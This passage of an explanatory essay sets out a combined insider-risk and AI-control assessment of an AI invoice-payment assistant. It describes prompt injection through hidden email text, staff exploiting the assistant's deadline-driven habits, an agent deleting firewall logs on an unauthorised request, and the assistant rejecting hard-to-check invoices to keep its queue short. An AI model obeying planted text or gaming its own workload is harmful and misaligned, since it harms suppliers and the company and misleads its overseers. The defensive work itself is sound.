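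According to Martin and Mercer, personnel security practitioners mostly don't think about AI insiders, and AI experts mostly don't think about insider risk. They want the two groups to work together, but they call the evidence on both kinds of insider "flimsy" and acknowledge that much of personnel security rests on custom. Even a practice that has been standard in banks for decades may never have been properly tested.

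Security teams and AI control researchers can at least share measurements. Shah and Flynn track how much activity a monitor covers, what share of misaligned behaviour it catches and how quickly someone responds. An accounts department could measure its second-signature checks in the same way.

### A combined assessment of the invoice assistant

The following assessment is a synthesis of methods from threat modelling, insider-risk work and AI control. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

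#### List its powers

The team begins with everything the assistant can do, including things that nobody meant to let it do.

| Power | Why the assistant has it | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Reading supplier email | To find invoices | The assistant finds a manager's password in an old message |
| Keeping notes | To remember earlier decisions | A supplier's false claim affects payments for months |
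| Requesting payments | To pay invoices | Up to 350,000 euros leaves the company in a week |
| Rejecting invoices | To filter out errors | An honest supplier goes unpaid and stops work |
| Advising managers | Nobody decided this | A manager grants more access because the assistant claims to need it |

The last two are easy to miss because rejecting an invoice moves no money and giving advice requires no system permission. Once the list is complete, the team removes whatever the job does not require. It should also consider whether the assistant could prepare payments for a person to release instead of making them itself, which would be closer to the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks.

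#### Repeat the analysis under each role

For each power, the team considers how an outsider, a person with a staff login and the assistant itself could cause harm. Payments usually get the most attention, so the power to reject invoices better illustrates what this step adds.

A rival cleaning firm could send an email with hidden text that gets the assistant to reject the current firm's invoices. A clerk could order the assistant to hold a supplier's invoices until the supplier pays the clerk a bribe. The assistant could also reject any invoice that takes a long time to check, because this keeps its queue short. A payment cap and a two-day delay would not prevent any of these, since no money leaves the company. The company needs a weekly list of unpaid invoices, compiled from the original emails without the assistant's help, and a phone number that suppliers can call to reach a person. Both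 are cheap, but a team that considered only theft would have no reason to add them.

The team should assign roles according to whether the person instructing the agent has the authority to do so, rather than whether they work for the company. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. The employee is not in the IT group that has the right to order this, so the agent is a victim, like Meta's support assistant. The remedy is to check the employee's permissions before the agent acts.

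#### Examine the roles in pairs

Some attacks can be understood only by considering two roles together. In the first pair, the assistant is a victim and then a tool. A supplier's hidden text gets it to send the clerk a link to a fake login page. The supplier then steals the clerk's session and uses it to order the assistant to make payments. A filter on incoming invoices would not catch those orders.

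The tool and adversary roles can also combine. A clerk may notice that the assistant tends to pay unmatched invoices on Friday afternoons, when its deadline is close, and start forwarding the cleaning firm's invoices at that time. The clerk never gives a dishonest order, so the log contains nothing incriminating. The victim and adversary roles can combine if a supplier discovers the same weakness. The supplier could add a line such as "order number to follow" to an invoice, giving the assistant an excuse to pay. The line contains no command, so a filter that looks for instructions would probably let it through.

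For each pair, the team looks for a safeguard that would break the chain. If staff logins worked only on company computers, the stolen session would be useless. Requiring a matching order from a system that the assistant can't change would stop the other two chains.

#### Stop trusting the assistant

The team writes down what each safeguard relies on, then crosses out every safeguard that depends on the assistant, on another copy of the same model or on anything the assistant can edit. That removes the reviewing copy, the assistant's training to rank instructions and any approval screen that displays the assistant's own summary. The payment caps and the matching order remain, as long as the assistant can't alter them.

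The remaining safeguards should keep the worst loss to an amount the company could survive. If they don't, the company should reduce the assistant's powers instead of adding another safeguard of the kind it has just crossed out.

Nadella argues that the most trustworthy system will be the one whose model people need to trust least. That is a good standard for this step, but a company that applied it everywhere would overlook how much models differ in their resistance to prompt injection. Choosing a more resistant model leaves fewer incidents for the outer safeguards to contain. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. The team should check that the off switch works without the assistant's cooperation, and find out what happens to half-finished payments.

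#### Test each assumption separately

A test of the whole system can hide a broken part. If the team submits 50 wrongful payments and the fixed rule stops them all, the team has learned nothing about the reviewer. It should send the payments straight to the reviewer in a sandbox. Even if the reviewer catches all 50, its true miss rate could be about 6 per cent, because a reviewer with that miss rate would catch all 50 about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to the kind of payment tested, so white text, a clerk's fraud and the assistant's own misbehaviour each need a separate trial.

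Other assumptions need simpler tests:

- To find out whether the assistant can change the fixed rule, an engineer logs in with the assistant's credentials and tries.
- To find out whether anyone reads the weekly payment list, the team adds a false invoice to it.
- To find out whether the records are good enough, an investigator reconstructs an old payment without opening the assistant's notes.

Testing for misalignment takes more thought. Pistillo and colleagues advise testing a model under the conditions of its actual job. For the invoice assistant, the test should include an unmatched invoice with a Friday deadline and a manager's password in the inbox.

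The team should then test the safeguards together to look for shared failures.

It should also measure how long people take to react. Companies in the Trellix survey estimated that they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Pogorelec. If the invoice company were as fast, it could stop a wrongful payment during the two-day hold, but it would often be too late if it checked the list of held payments only on Fridays.

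#### Decide who investigates

The company should also name in advance the person who will lead an investigation when nobody knows what caused a payment. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish malice from a mistake or a compromised account when someone or something uses legitimate credentials. In the Trellix survey, 79 per cent of respondents said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

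Without a lead investigator, each department may look for the kind of cause it knows best. The security team will search the invoice for hidden text while the personnel department questions the clerk, and perhaps nobody will contact the AI developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that CISA recommends drawing on security, legal, personnel and operational staff. The invoice company should add a contact at the AI developer to that group. The accounts manager should not lead the investigation because they may have approved the payment. In a small company, an outside auditor could lead it.

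The lead investigator needs the power to pause the assistant and suspend the clerk's access at the same time, without accusing either the clerk or the supplier. The company's contract should require the AI developer to preserve its records and answer questions, because the company will have less bargaining power after an incident. Nadella also wants companies to inform those affected and share which controls failed. If the model is at fault, the developer's other customers need to know, since their assistants may run on the same model.
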